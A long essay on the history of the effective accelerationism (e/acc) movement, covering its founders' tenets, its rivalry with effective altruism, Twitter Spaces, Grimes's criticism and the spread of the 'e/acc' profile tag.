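Neither founder seems to have answered Hume's objection directly. Perhaps the nearest thing to a reply is Verdon's claim on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the universe is "biased towards certain futures". He said that the laws of physics make a better future likely "statistically", and that "we can make it so". He added that beliefs about the future help bring it about, so pessimism is destructive and optimism makes a better future more likely.

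This deals reasonably well with the aeroplane, since a tendency can leave room for people to help or hinder it, just as a loaded die still has to be rolled. It doesn't supply the missing premise, because it again assumes a moral judgement in the word "better". Verdon came closer to supplying one when he said that people cooperate far more while a civilisation is growing than when it is shrinking and they have to "decide how to split the pie". That is an ordinary argument from human welfare, and a fairly good one. Bayeslord later wrote something similar in the essay "Nativism is decel". Its opening, as shown on Reletter, warns that a society with little or no growth will eventually consume itself.

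Citation Needed calls both e/acc and effective altruism "a thin philosophical veneer" on the technology industry's "same old impulses". This criticism is fair for the economic half of the tenets post, because the case for markets and growth doesn't depend on thermodynamics. It is less fair for the post-human half. Jezos argued that intelligence should leave the body because he took his cosmic principle seriously, and few people who merely wanted less regulation would have reached that conclusion.

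Some sympathetic readers also liked the physics best. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* calls the tenets post the most interesting of the founding texts and quotes its opening on dissipative adaptation. Jezos kept using cosmic language. In a post quoted by Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), he told rivals who were building a god in the human image that e/acc was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

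### Notes in a hurry

The tenets post looks as hurried as its authors said it was, with "suppress", "variance" and "governance" each misspelt at least once. The authors link notes with "hence", "as such" and "this is a byproduct of", which makes the list read like a proof, although many of the links are analogies. Bullet points let a writer put one claim after another without explaining how the second follows from the first. They also let readers pick the claims they like, so an investor could quote the note about free markets and never mention the one about leaving biology behind.

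Six weeks after the movement got its name, its fullest statement already treated the post-human future as optional for supporters. One of the notes reads, "Parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff) consider ourselves post-humanists." The word "ourselves" suggests that Jezos wrote the line, and he is the only person named, even though bayeslord was the co-author. Bayeslord may have disagreed, or may just not have wanted to be listed.

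The post ends by inviting readers to follow the authors on Twitter, where they "often host Twitter spaces discussing these ideas". Readers could ask there what a terse note meant, and the discussions were also a good way to recruit them.

### The founders on alignment

The tenets post does not use the word "alignment". It answers both "AGI alarmists" and "proponents of deceleration" by saying that adaptation will favour higher forms of intelligence. A reader could reasonably take this to mean that there is no need to make AI do what people intend. The supporter who told growing_daniel that the point was to let the robots win had drawn a cruder version of that conclusion.

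Bayeslord insisted that the founders did not oppose alignment work. That claim is easiest to reconcile with the tenets post if alignment means making products that work. Customers don't want an AI system that ignores their instructions, so competition gives companies a reason to fix it without anyone having to control the process from above.

The post's aim is much harder to reconcile with alignment if alignment means keeping very powerful AI under human direction permanently. If the aim is to increase intelligence wherever it can live, a conscious machine that outcompeted humanity would count as a success by the post's standard. Verdon didn't go that far when he spoke to Fridman, but he did want language models to explore ideas with fewer restrictions than many people would like. He expected "synthetic intelligences" to make good points one day about how to run civilisation, and thought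 "we should hear them out".

Alignment fits better with swarthy's newsletter than with the tenets post. In the eighth point, swarthy writes that the people who first control AI's settings will shape the future of consciousness, which is a good reason to care what those settings are. When Andr3jH gave alignment its own star on the joke e/acc flag of 19 June, only swarthy's version was available, as the tenets post came out three weeks later.

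## The name as a parody of effective altruism and a challenge to it

Jezos and bayeslord mentioned effective altruism only once in the tenets post, but half of the movement's name comes from it. Effective altruists use "effective" to set themselves apart from people who give to charity without checking whether their gifts do any good. Effective accelerationists use the word to claim the same rigour for a cause that many effective altruists fear, the fastest possible development of AI.

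The ending is also a joke about the older accelerationists, though a gentler one. The letter in L/Acc or R/Acc stood for a position on capitalism, which "effective" does not. The word also clashes with the unconditional camp's "anti-praxis", which left little room for being effective at speeding capitalism up. Few people who laughed at the name in 2022 can have known this, and the founders don't seem to have explained this half of the joke.

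Matt Colquhoun had written that January that the old accelerationist scene was dead. In Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), a blog post of 20 December, he wrote, "E/acc is rubbish, of course." He thought it merely rebranded an old faith in markets for the age of AI, but he did discuss Andreessen's manifesto for ninety minutes on a podcast.

Other people soon changed the letter again. On 8 March 2023 the musician Grimes suggested "A / acc", for aligned acceleration, in a tweet saved by Know Your Meme. She asked how she could persuade people to speed everything up and also do a thousand times more alignment research. Later that year Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc". Verdon described it on the Lex Fridman Podcast as an attempt at a middle ground between e/acc on one side and EA and AI safety on the other. The name e/acc had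 begun as a joke about effective altruism, but by then people were treating it as the opposite of effective altruism.

### How much of it was a joke

The strongest case for reading e/acc as only a joke comes from one of its defenders. Mike Solana, in *Thot Police*, a December 2023 article for his publication Pirate Wires, wrote that the founders had obviously chosen a "joke name" to mock effective altruism. In his opinion e/acc was "not even a movement", just a funny meme in favour of technology. But he was defending Jezos against *Forbes* at the time, which gave him a reason to make e/acc sound harmless. In the same passage he remarked that effective altruism increasingly looked like a cult, so he was not treating the rivalry as a joke. Rationalist critics replied that memes don't publish manifestos or ask people to take sides. (Rationalists are the community around LessWrong, who try to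 reason more clearly and overcome their biases.)

Nadia Asparouhova saw the name as both a parody of effective altruism and a challenge to it. In The New Atlantis, she called it "a jab against EA" and counted effective altruism among e/acc's chief adversaries.

Her view has support from the first day, when swarthy denied in the first newsletter that e/acc was the same as effective altruism. Parody depends on people noticing a resemblance, so people who only wanted a laugh would probably not have corrected the confusion.

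*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* mentions effective altruism only once, and that mention is also serious, but narrow. Jezos and bayeslord contrast their dislike of over-regulation with the "anti-AGI factions of EA". The word "factions" excludes effective altruists who work on malaria or factory farming. A footnote explains what "EA" stands for, so Jezos and bayeslord apparently expected some readers not to know, and those readers would have missed the joke in the name. The post contains more criticism of transhumanists than of effective altruists.

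Verdon later told Fridman that e/acc was fun and rebellious, and that part of its appeal was a "meta-irony" that left people unsure whether its supporters were serious. He also gave a strategic reason for opposing effective altruism. A cautious outlook had been "taking over Silicon Valley", he said, and a movement at the other extreme would widen the range of acceptable opinion. He thought the best balance between central control and decentralisation lay "somewhere in the middle", and that polarising the industry would start a conversation that might lead to it.

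This is a much more modest claim than following the "will of the universe". On this account, e/acc deliberately overstates its case, and its supporters need not believe the extreme position is correct. The account may also be partly hindsight. According to Asparouhova, people in technology mostly supported AI safety as a gesture of goodwill, much as a financier might support the arts, until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Effective altruism was rich and fashionable in spring 2022, but caution about AI was probably not yet the industry's dominant view.

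### A different measure of good

Verdon told Fridman that both movements were trying to do good but disagreed about the "loss function", which in machine learning is the quantity that engineers train a system to minimize. He said effective altruists add up pleasure and suffering over time, in units called hedons. He thought this could mislead people into spending their efforts on the pain of farmed shrimp, or settling for "wireheading", stimulating the brain to feel good while everything else decays.

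E/acc would instead measure a civilisation's progress by the energy it uses. Verdon preferred energy to economic output because the value of money shifts, while energy is a physical quantity with "not many ways to game it". The usual measure is the Kardashev scale, on which a Type I civilisation uses as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, a Type II uses all of its star's output, and a Type III uses all of its galaxy's.

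His criticism has some force against anyone who thinks pleasure is the only good, but effective altruism doesn't require that belief. Some effective altruists do work on shrimp welfare, and they would answer that if shrimp can suffer, the enormous number of them is a reason to care.

Energy use is also easier to game than he suggested. A country could double its consumption by heating the open air, without making anyone better off. The tenets post partly avoids this problem by making civilisation's goal to convert energy into "utility", but then somebody has to decide what is useful and to whom, which effective altruists were already trying to do.

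The two movements also recommend different ways of helping. Mother Jones contrasted altruists who favour charitable giving with accelerationists who want every dollar of technology money to go back into technology companies. Verdon made a milder version of the accelerationist argument to Fridman, saying that a non-profit stops working when its money runs out, while a profitable company can sustain itself and grow. This is a real challenge to effective altruism, but the argument is weaker for people who are too poor to be customers, because giving can reach them when a market doesn't.

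The name drops the word "altruism", but Verdon eventually claimed that too. In remarks that Truthdig quotes, he called e/acc "emergent altruism", meaning good that comes from the bottom up through competition. He defined "effective" as finding the actions with "the highest impact on the expansion of the scope and scale of civilization". "Effective" had started as a joke in the name, but this definition was serious and, apart from the goal, very close to the one effective altruists use.

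### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was probably the best-known effective altruist in 2022 and one of the movement's biggest donors. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The collapse badly damaged effective altruism's reputation.

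The name e/acc was already more than five months old when FTX collapsed, so it did not begin as part of the backlash. Bankman-Fried's success may have mattered more to the founders than his failure. According to bayeslord, Bankman-Fried's growing political influence had come up in conversation with Jezos before e/acc had a name. Bayeslord said this after the collapse, which may have coloured the memory, but the account fits the dates.

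The collapse of FTX could still have helped e/acc grow. People who had lost faith in effective altruism might have wanted an alternative, and the joke in the name would have seemed sharper once effective altruism was in disgrace. The best evidence would be supporters saying that FTX had changed their minds, or a jump in interest in mid-November 2022.

Asparouhova's explanation of e/acc's wider appeal includes ChatGPT's success and years of public hostility towards technology companies, but not FTX. When Fridman asked Verdon what had gone wrong with effective altruism, Verdon replied that it had begun as a healthy community, then started "routing capital" and acquiring power over governments and AI companies, and that this sometimes corrupts people. He gave OpenAI's board as an example. He may have had Bankman-Fried in mind too, but he didn't name him.

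Any effect of FTX's bankruptcy is very hard to isolate, because OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days later. Know Your Meme's dated examples include nothing between 17 October and 14 December 2022. Two tweets from October had 176 and 214 likes, while three from January to March 2023 had between about 1,100 and 4,200. The editors presumably picked popular tweets, and one of the later three was by Grimes, who is famous, so the higher figures don't show how much the movement had grown. But the later tweets joke about energy use, AGI and AI's promise of abundance, and none mentions FTX, which suggests that AI rather than the bankruptcy drove any growth.

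FTX seems to have mattered more to how journalists later explained e/acc. Citation Needed observed that people outside Silicon Valley first heard of effective altruism through Bankman-Fried's rise and fall, and of e/acc through the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. Mother Jones introduced e/acc as a repudiation of the movement the "disgraced crypto mogul" had backed. Readers who learned of the two movements in that order could easily assume that the first scandal had caused the second.

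### How the targets of the joke responded

Effective altruists and rationalists were slow to take much notice of e/acc. On LessWrong and the EA Forum, the main website for effective altruists, the discussions that can be roughly dated come from 2023 or later. In the spring of 2023 or later, people on LessWrong were still describing e/acc as new and asking whether its thermodynamics made sense. Some readers on the EA Forum had assumed it was ironic.

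After well-known executives adopted the label, effective altruists argued about whether to respond to e/acc. Some thought its arguments were unusually weak and its followers too few to matter, so replying would only advertise it. Others worried that if no one replied, people open to persuasion would hear only one side.

Those who did answer mostly rejected the step from physics to morality, as the LessWrong essay on dissipative adaptation had done. They complained that supporters responded to this objection by changing the subject and telling them it was futile to resist the universe. The memes and insults annoyed them almost as much. They were angriest about the suggestion that it would be acceptable for machines to replace humanity, although by December 2023 some were careful to say that most people with "e/acc" in their profiles didn't believe this.

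Several of them also conceded that technology had improved nearly every measurable aspect of human life, and that a society that stopped advancing would face dangers of its own. A few thought that a consistent utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, had to agree with the founders that human bodies aren't special.

Truthdig reproduces two concessions made on Twitter. When someone asked whether there was an e/acc for everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI warfare and authoritarian surveillance, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered that "the term for that kind of e/acc is 'doomer'", a nickname for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc on literally everything" except building human-level AI.

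Outsiders could see that the two camps were competing for the same people. On 10 March 2023, a Twitter user called colossusofdoubt mocked a first-year software engineer who gets his opinions about AI from LessWrong and will drop them the following week after reading some e/acc tweets.

### Close relatives

The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of both movements, called their quarrel a "family dispute" in a Truthdig essay written soon after Sam Altman returned to OpenAI. Torres placed the two about an inch apart on a map of ideologies five feet across, with AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers, about three feet from both.

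Torres was comparing e/acc with longtermism in particular. Longtermists are the effective altruists who give most weight to the very distant future, because most of the people who could ever live would live then. The resemblances are detailed:

- William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, wrote that if future people live well enough, a civilisation twice as large is "twice as good", and drew from this a moral case for settling space.
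- MacAskill also feared technological stagnation. Verdon called stagnation "far more dangerous than growth".
- Toby Ord, another co-founder, extended the Kardashev scale to a civilisation that harnesses the whole universe. He put humanity's present power use at about 12 trillion watts, roughly a ten-thousandth of what the planet could supply.
- Ord and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both thought that keeping humanity as it is for ever would waste its potential.

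Jezos and bayeslord liked to contrast e/acc with transhumanism, accusing transhumanists of clinging to the human form. But Torres pointed out that most transhumanists would be content with bodies of metal and wire, or with no body at all. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded to accelerate the development of AI, before Yudkowsky changed his mind about the danger.

The comparison fits the theorists on each side best. Torres acknowledged that effective altruism is a broad movement, which focused entirely on global poverty when it formed around 2009. Someone who joined it to pay for mosquito nets has little in common with Jezos, and many e/acc supporters wanted economic growth and had no view about galaxies.

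Verdon said that the movements "align on quite a few things" and diverge mainly over AI, and Torres agreed that the risk from AI was the most significant difference. Verdon put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero". That estimate is hard to reconcile with his statement to Fridman that the world is too chaotic for anybody to estimate such a probability.

Torres makes the difference sound smaller than it is. A shared vision of the future doesn't bring the two sides any closer on what to do about AI, and may widen their disagreement. If civilisation could last for trillions of years, reaching the stars a decade late would sacrifice almost nothing, and saving that decade would not justify a 1 per cent chance of never reaching them. A longtermist who takes the risk seriously therefore has an unusually strong reason to slow down. An accelerationist can draw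 the opposite conclusion from the same vision only by believing that the risk is negligible or that delay itself threatens survival. Verdon believed both, and wrote that "deceleration is the real killer".

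## Twitter Spaces, group chats and parties as participants described them

The founders of e/acc got to know each other partly by attacking effective altruists in late-night voice conversations. In the Space with Andreessen that diyhpl.us transcribed, Jezos recalled bonding with the others over their dislike of EA, AI safety and the "hallmonitor complex", his name for people who want to control how everybody else lives.

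In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), a machine transcript of a Space from 4 February 2024, Verdon said he started using Spaces to find people in technology who thought as he did. He had been working at Google X, the experimental laboratory of Google's parent company, on something so secret that he hardly socialised even with colleagues, and he felt isolated in Mountain View. He compared the 3 a.m. conversations to a "late night campfire" where hunters compare notes at the end of the day.

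Bayeslord told Andreessen that these Spaces drew five or ten people, maybe 20, at three or four in the morning. In a group that small, everyone can speak and regulars soon recognise each other's voices, which makes it easier to trust someone who uses a pseudonym.

Accounts differ on when these conversations took place. Nadia Asparouhova, in The New Atlantis, puts them in the early days of the pandemic. That is too early, because Twitter only began testing Spaces in December 2020 and didn't let every user host one until October 2021. Verdon guessed 2021, "year two" of Covid. Bayeslord said in March 2023 that they had been talking in Spaces "a year ago", which would be a couple of months before the name appeared. Some of them probably met in 2021 and worked out the shared philosophy in the spring of 2022.

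Bayeslord also estimated in March 2023 that they had spent thousands of hours in Spaces. Even two thousand hours since the start of 2022 would mean about four and a half hours every night, so the estimate was probably exaggerated. A quarter of that would still have been a lot for people with demanding jobs.

### How a Space ran

A Space is a live audio room where the host decides who may speak and listeners can request the microphone. Bayeslord's account advertised the Space with Andreessen, and bayeslord opened the one with Grimes nine days later, beginning with a comic sales pitch for timeshares in the singularity. Bayeslord then said that the main speakers would talk first and the second half would be looser.

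By then some Spaces were planned in advance. The tweet bayeslord posted for the Andreessen Space dates from 25 February 2023, based on the posting time encoded in its web address, six days before the date on the transcript. Others were still impromptu. At the Space in February 2024, Verdon thanked his host for scheduling it a day ahead, saying he usually held them on impulse at less convenient hours. That Space lasted two hours and 49 minutes.

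Conversations often changed subject, and one with Andreessen moved from physics to Covid policy. Jezos thought that American states had found good rules faster than China because each could try its own. Andreessen told a long story about Lenin, whom he described as a crank writing articles that nobody read until the German government put him on a train to Russia. He drew the lesson "beware of scribblers", by which he meant people who write about AI safety, though it would apply equally to the two people writing e/acc's Substack.

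Amjad Masad, the head of the software company Replit, asked many of the questions that night and gave many of the answers. Andreessen remarked that they were all "in violent agreement". Agreeing is a pleasant way for strangers to become a group, but it doesn't test their ideas very hard. Jezos told Grimes that long audio conversations might allow the "proper debates" that a tweet could not, and her visit came much closer to a debate.

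### From conversation to newsletter

The founders agree that their newsletters began as notes on these conversations. Bayeslord recalled that "someone took notes" once on what they were saying to five people at 2 a.m., and that they put the result on Substack. The introduction to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also traces the post to earlier conversations.

It is less clear whose notes came first. In February 2024 Verdon said the first blog post was on his own "original substack", which he seems to have lost access to (the transcript is garbled here). But the tenets post credits the original to swarthy. Verdon may have written another early post that has since vanished, or he may have been thinking of the loss of his first Twitter account. The tenets post's 2022 wording is better evidence, because he wrote it within six weeks of the event and his readers could check it.

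Verdon also remembered writing the tenets post as "a set of notes for myself". It may have started that way, but the published version includes a list of replies to opponents and an invitation to follow the authors, which private notes wouldn't need.

The private conversations have left much less evidence. Kevin Roose's *New York Times* column of December 2023, which an Indian news site reprinted as *The Automation Race*, mentions group chats alongside Spaces as places where the group bonded, but nobody seems to have published the messages. Bayeslord gave a hint of what people discussed in private when Andreessen asked what might turn the quarrel over AI violent. He answered that they had talked about this a lot in private and that it was controversial to bring up. Bayeslord later disavowed "any and all physical violence in the name of e/acc".

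Private messages could also calm a public argument. Grimes said that before her Space, somebody had sent her part of a podcast by the founders, and that she agreed with it. She hadn't realised from their tweets that they held these views.

### Why they hid their names

Jezos told Grimes that the founders had all been machine-learning engineers at big technology companies and had opened anonymous accounts to say what they believed without "the PR department coming in and censoring our tweets". Asparouhova also reports that they used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work.

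On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon put more emphasis on the freedom to try out ideas, since little is at stake on an account with perhaps 20 followers. He enjoyed building an audience from nothing, which he compared to restarting a video game you already know how to beat. He also said secrecy was normal at Google X, where he couldn't discuss his work even with other Google employees.

These reasons are compatible, since a man who can't discuss his job and whose employer might object to his opinions has good reason to use a pseudonym. But they all date from 2023 or later, and the tenets post doesn't explain the pseudonyms. Pseudonyms also offered less protection in Spaces than in tweets, because Verdon spoke in his own voice in Spaces, and this later helped reporters identify him.

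Verdon said he first thought of Beff as a character who expressed Verdon's own thoughts, made "a bit more extreme". Then people who met him began insisting that he was Beff, and he came to agree. The early tweets are the best evidence of what he was saying in 2022, but they are harder to interpret because he sometimes overstated his views.

Verdon had to build his Twitter audience twice. He says that Twitter locked him out of his original account, @BasedBeff, after he tweeted that Covid had come from a laboratory. The company wanted him to log in and delete the tweet, but he had registered with a disposable email address to protect his identity and couldn't get back in. He places this shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. If so, he built most of the following he had when *Forbes* named him, about 50,000 by his count, in little more than a year. People in the Spaces already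 knew him, so he wasn't starting entirely from nothing the second time.

Masad, who was outside the founders' circle, told Grimes that when he tweeted an opinion, people would reply "oh that's e/acc". Jezos also kept appearing in his notifications. Eventually Masad read what the founders had written and found that it explained the world "in ways that I already understand".

This was an easy and effective way to recruit, because someone only had to tell Masad that there was a word for what he already thought. It also fits bayeslord's view that the beliefs were widespread before they had a label. But Masad was a technology founder who liked fast growth, so his experience doesn't show how less sympathetic people reacted to the label.

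### Grimes's warning

Grimes told the founders "You are freaking people out" on 12 March 2023. An attendee's transcript, diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), gives that date, and the ID of the tweet that carried the conversation corresponds to about 9:20 p.m. in California the same day. Bayeslord also mentioned the podcast "we just did" with Moment of Zen, which came out on 11 March. Asparouhova, writing for an issue dated Winter 2024, says only that it was "last March", which could be misread as March 2024.

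Four days earlier she had proposed "aligned acceleration" on Twitter. The Space was her first, and she apologised during it for the noise of a children's playdate. Her complaint was about how the founders talked. She said she opposed the doomers too, and she called the dispute a "good natured joust".

She thought their posts would bring about what they feared. When they wrote that trying to stop the train was futile, people at non-profits panicked and asked for regulation. She said she had recently had to beg a powerful lobbyist not to push for regulation in response to things e/acc's founders had said. Posts mocking the doomers also sent curious readers to look up the doomers' arguments, and far more had been written on that side than in favor of optimism.

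Her evidence came from parties and private conversations, so nobody can check it. She said that people at parties who wanted researchers to understand how AI models work inside now felt they had to apologise before saying so, in case they sounded like doomers. She also found the constant attacks on Eliezer Yudkowsky "kind of mean", and warned that a movement that looked aggressive and male-dominated would drive people away.

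In context, Grimes was warning that officials might soon react to e/acc, not reporting that they already had. Asparouhova joins the remark to the one about panic at non-profits as if Grimes had said them together. In the transcript, both founders ask questions in between, and Grimes concedes that the political talk she has heard of was probably not about them.

Jezos refused to tone it down. He argued that fear of AI was making people depressed and that ridicule could calm them. He also thought it was unfair to ask the weaker side to hold back, since Yudkowsky had been famous for years and influenced executives at huge companies, while "we're just some anons on twitter". That description was becoming outdated, as within nine days he had shared a Space with one of Silicon Valley's best-known investors and another with a pop star.

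Bayeslord conceded more, agreeing that newcomers wouldn't know whether e/acc was attacking safety research or only the politics around it. Grimes replied that the founders should treat every tweet as if the whole world were reading it. She advised them to open new anonymous accounts for their jokes, because any post about AI from an account with more than 30,000 followers could now cause chaos.

They disagreed more sharply about open models. A few weeks earlier Meta had released LLaMA, a language model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, had since leaked online. Programmers were already running it on laptops. Masad said that needless fear had delayed such models by three years, and that nothing terrible had happened since. Grimes answered that a few quiet days proved little. She said that someone came to her house to try to kill her a year after her home address leaked.

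Masad's evidence was weak, because harm can take much longer than a few days to appear. He was more accurate when he predicted that night that Yudkowsky was about to become famous, especially if he went on Fridman's podcast. Fridman published an interview with Yudkowsky before the end of the month.

### Hackathons and a nightclub

Some supporters were already meeting in person. By October 2022, one of them had explained e/acc to growing_daniel at a meetup. In March 2023, Jezos told Andreessen that there were parties where e/acc supporters and effective altruists "hang out and it's all good".

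Roose also mentions hackathons "in the Bay Area and beyond". They suited a movement that told its members to build things, and newcomers could take part without having read any thermodynamics. Roose doesn't describe any of them, so it is hard to say how many there were or when they started.

The party he does describe took place in San Francisco on Monday 6 November 2023, a few hours after OpenAI's developer event and several blocks away from it. Hundreds of people packed into a three-storey nightclub. The crowd was mostly young and mostly male, and danced under coloured lights and screens showing anime. A big banner read "Accelerate or Die", and a start-up handed out fliers announcing that "the messenger to the gods" was available.

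Another sign had a diagram of a neural network with the words "Come and Take It". Texan rebels put that slogan on a flag in 1835, with a picture of a cannon they refused to give up, and American gun owners still use it. Verdon also compared AI to guns in AlphaGrowth's transcript three months later, when he objected to a future in which people would have to register the chips that run AI "like it's a gun".

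The party was called "Keep AI Open", and Grimes was the DJ. In March she had questioned whether everyone should have access to powerful models, so her set was not necessarily an endorsement. The size of the crowd is also a poor guide to the size of the movement, since some of the hundreds who attended surely came for the music or because they were in town for OpenAI's event.

The movement had grown from five listeners at 2 a.m. to a crowd that could fill three floors. Roose called the party "a coming-out bash of sorts". When he first heard of e/acc about a year earlier, it seemed to him to be mainly bored technology workers talking late at night, and he dismissed it as a fringe novelty. Since he had no reason to flatter the founders, his impression supports their account of the early days.

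### What the founders remember intending

Bayeslord's memory of what worried them is the recollection best supported by the writings of 2022. In the 2019 paper that bayeslord brought up with Andreessen, Nick Bostrom had discussed constant surveillance and global government as ways to stop somebody destroying civilisation with a new technology. "I just don't want to live in a panopticon," bayeslord said, using the name of a prison in which a guard can watch every inmate. The same unusual word appears in the tenets post, in the phrase "CCP-style panopticon" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party).

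Verdon said in 2024 that he wanted to give people "permission" to leave their jobs and build something. This emphasis on personal agency also goes back to the first newsletter, in which Swarthy insisted on human agency.

The best-known explanation is harder to find in the writings of 2022. Jezos told Grimes that his friends in big technology companies got depressed because everyone told them their work was harmful, so he had thought, "let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". Asparouhova and Roose both quote this line, but the wording appears in the attendee's transcript and Roose acknowledges relying on a transcript, so the repetition adds little corroboration. The explanation rests on a single recollection from more than nine months after the founding. The tenets post mentions neither heroes nor unhappy engineers, and Jezos's tweet of 1 June 2022 was about engineers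 who were angry with gatekeepers.

He has also said that fear of AI contributed to suicides. In March 2023 he spoke of hearing about friends, and in February 2024 he spoke of friends of friends. Such news may well have affected him deeply, but second-hand reports can't establish why anyone died. The tenets post does not mention the deaths.

The list of opponents also grew. In July 2022 the targets were technocrats, "AGI alarmists" and people who wanted to slow technology down. In *Ep 76* of his podcast, Joe Lonsdale summarised Verdon's purpose as resisting the "degrowth and doomer movements", and also presented e/acc as an antidote to gloomy science fiction. Investors and founders outside AI could easily support this broader cause.

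Verdon's story also became grander. By February 2024 he was describing a three-phase plan that he had followed since he was seven or eight: understand physics, identify the technologies that would do most for civilisation, then build them. Changing the culture was an extra mission. The idea of a lifelong project wasn't new, since he had told Andreessen in March 2023 that he had been working on "some nugget" of e/acc all his life. It helps to explain why a physicist wrote a manifesto about entropy, but not the timing or why three other people were involved.

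He told Fridman that the founders had been engineering "high memetic fitness packets of information", meaning posts designed to spread. Bayeslord told Grimes that they had made beliefs they already held as catchy as possible but had never chosen a belief because it was catchy. Both men could be describing the same tweets. But bayeslord also said that they were "shocked" when the first notes took off, which suggests that their early success was not entirely planned.

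## How the "e/acc" profile tag spread, and what the numbers show

Most people who took up the name e/acc added it to their Twitter profile and probably never spoke in a Twitter Space. Adding the tag takes a few seconds. In a display name, it appears above every post and reply, so it promotes the movement even when the post has nothing to do with AI. A tag in the biography is less conspicuous because other users normally have to look at the profile to see it.

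*A Method to Analyze Multiple Social Identities in Twitter Bios* (Pathak, Madani and Joseph, 2021) uses the term "personal identifier" for a word or phrase in a biography that a stranger can understand as a statement of identity without other context, such as "mother" or "socialist". In 2022 almost nobody would have understood "e/acc" that way, which may have helped it spread. People who knew the tag could use it to find allies in a crowded argument, and its obscurity gave others a reason to ask what it meant, as several did.

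Mother Jones suggested that people also used the tag professionally, to show potential bosses and investors that they were vaguely transgressive and in on the idea. Santiago Cortés quoted Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory, comparing such labels to naming your university in your profile. Thelot thought people in technology found e/acc especially attractive because it let them claim both a good cause and a common enemy.

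*Can Marc Andreessen's e/acc techno-optimist vision work in fusty old Europe?* (Smith, 2023), an article for the start-up news site Sifted, describes the tag as a "profile badge of honour" for founders who used to display pictures of bored apes. Those cartoon apes were digital collectibles, and the cheapest cost more than $100,000 at their peak, so owning one proved that somebody had spent money. The e/acc tag proves much less, because the person displaying it might accept the whole thermodynamic argument, dislike regulation, hope to impress an investor or just enjoy the joke.

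### A few hundred likes in 2022

No count of e/acc profiles from 2022 seems to exist, so likes on tweets are the closest thing to a measure of the early audience. The totals listed on Know Your Meme are small. Andr3jH's flag joke of 19 June got over 200 likes in ten months. A tweet by bryancsk from 16 October got over 170 in six months, and one by growing_daniel from 17 October got over 200 in the same length of time.

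All three periods end in April 2023, more than four months after ChatGPT's release and a few weeks after the letter calling for a pause in AI training. Some of the likes may have come from people who discovered e/acc in 2023 and looked up old jokes, so the totals may overstate the 2022 audience.

Likes are also an unreliable count of supporters. Growing_daniel was making fun of e/acc, so some of the people who liked that tweet presumably disliked the movement, and one person could have liked all three tweets. Judging by the likes, a few hundred people probably knew what e/acc was and cared enough to react. That fits bayeslord's memory of Spaces with five to 20 listeners.

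The entry is a small piece of evidence that e/acc was spreading, because by April 2023 professional cataloguers of internet jokes thought it worth including.

### Who adopted the tag, and when

Twitter publishes no history of profile changes, but for a while a tool called Spoonbill logged edits to people's bios. *Creeping as a Service (CraaS)* (Adegbuyi, 2021), an essay about the tool, reports that Elon Musk changed his bio 23 times in 2020 and gives the time of a later change to the minute. Similar logs for Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan would show when each adopted the tag. Without them, we can only narrow down the dates from when other people noticed it.

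Andreessen probably added the tag to his profile between March and September 2023. On 3 March he was still asking the founders whether his view counted as e/acc, which suggests he hadn't yet added it. The Irish Times (2023) reported on 7 September that both he and Tan had done so. An undated issue of Ben's Bites, an AI newsletter, said e/acc had been attracting the two men "since this summer". That suggests the later part of the period, but the phrase is vague and doesn't mention their profiles. In November Andreessen used the label as a slogan, posting "E/acc!" during the weekend after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, as Lichtenberg (2023) reported in *Fortune*.

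There is no comparable starting date for Tan's use of the tag. In September he co-hosted a panel on e/acc at which Beff Jezos appeared on a screen as a muscular, bare-chested avatar. Mother Jones later found the tag in the display names of Tan and Martin Shkreli, a former drug-company executive notorious for raising the price of a medicine. The article says Altman was dismissed "this month" but also mentions the unmasking of Jezos in early December, so most of it was evidently written in November and updated later. Shkreli had therefore adopted the tag by about the end of 2023.

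The evidence for three other well-known figures is weaker. The New Atlantis groups Andreessen and Tan with Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the note-taking company Notion; Ciaran Lee, a co-founder of the customer-service company Intercom; and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former official. It describes all five as technology figures whose attention e/acc had caught, "some of whom" added the tag to their names and biographies. Andreessen and Tan did, so "some" might mean only those two. The essay was out by 13 February 2024, so the other three were interested by then, but their interest may have begun after the end of 2023.

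Nick Land tweeted "I like e/acc" in August 2023, though he acknowledged that his support risked "cursing" the movement. There is no sign that he added the tag to his profile.

Less famous users were adopting the tag too. Daniel Bashir, a machine-learning engineer and an editor at the AI publication The Gradient, told Santiago Cortés in early December that he had noticed it on more and more profiles "a few months ago". The Irish Times wrote in September that it had "begun popping up". By both accounts, the tag became widely visible around the middle of 2023. But neither Bashir nor the newspaper counted profiles, and what people notice on Twitter depends heavily on whom they follow. Santiago Cortés looked at the profiles and found the Silicon Valley regulars she expected, plus a larger number of ordinary users.

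The only figure on who effective accelerationists were comes from an informal Twitter poll about their politics, in which respondents split roughly evenly between left and right. Anyone who saw the poll could vote, whether or not they supported e/acc, so the result is mainly evidence against the idea that everyone involved was on the right.

### Forks and "pronouns for tech people"

Supporters called variants of the tag, such as a/acc and d/acc, "forks", the software term for copies of a project that other people take in a new direction. On 7 September 2023, a user called tekbog joked, "are you Beff Jezos? name 10 e/acc forks". By December, Santiago Cortés had found at least seven variants.

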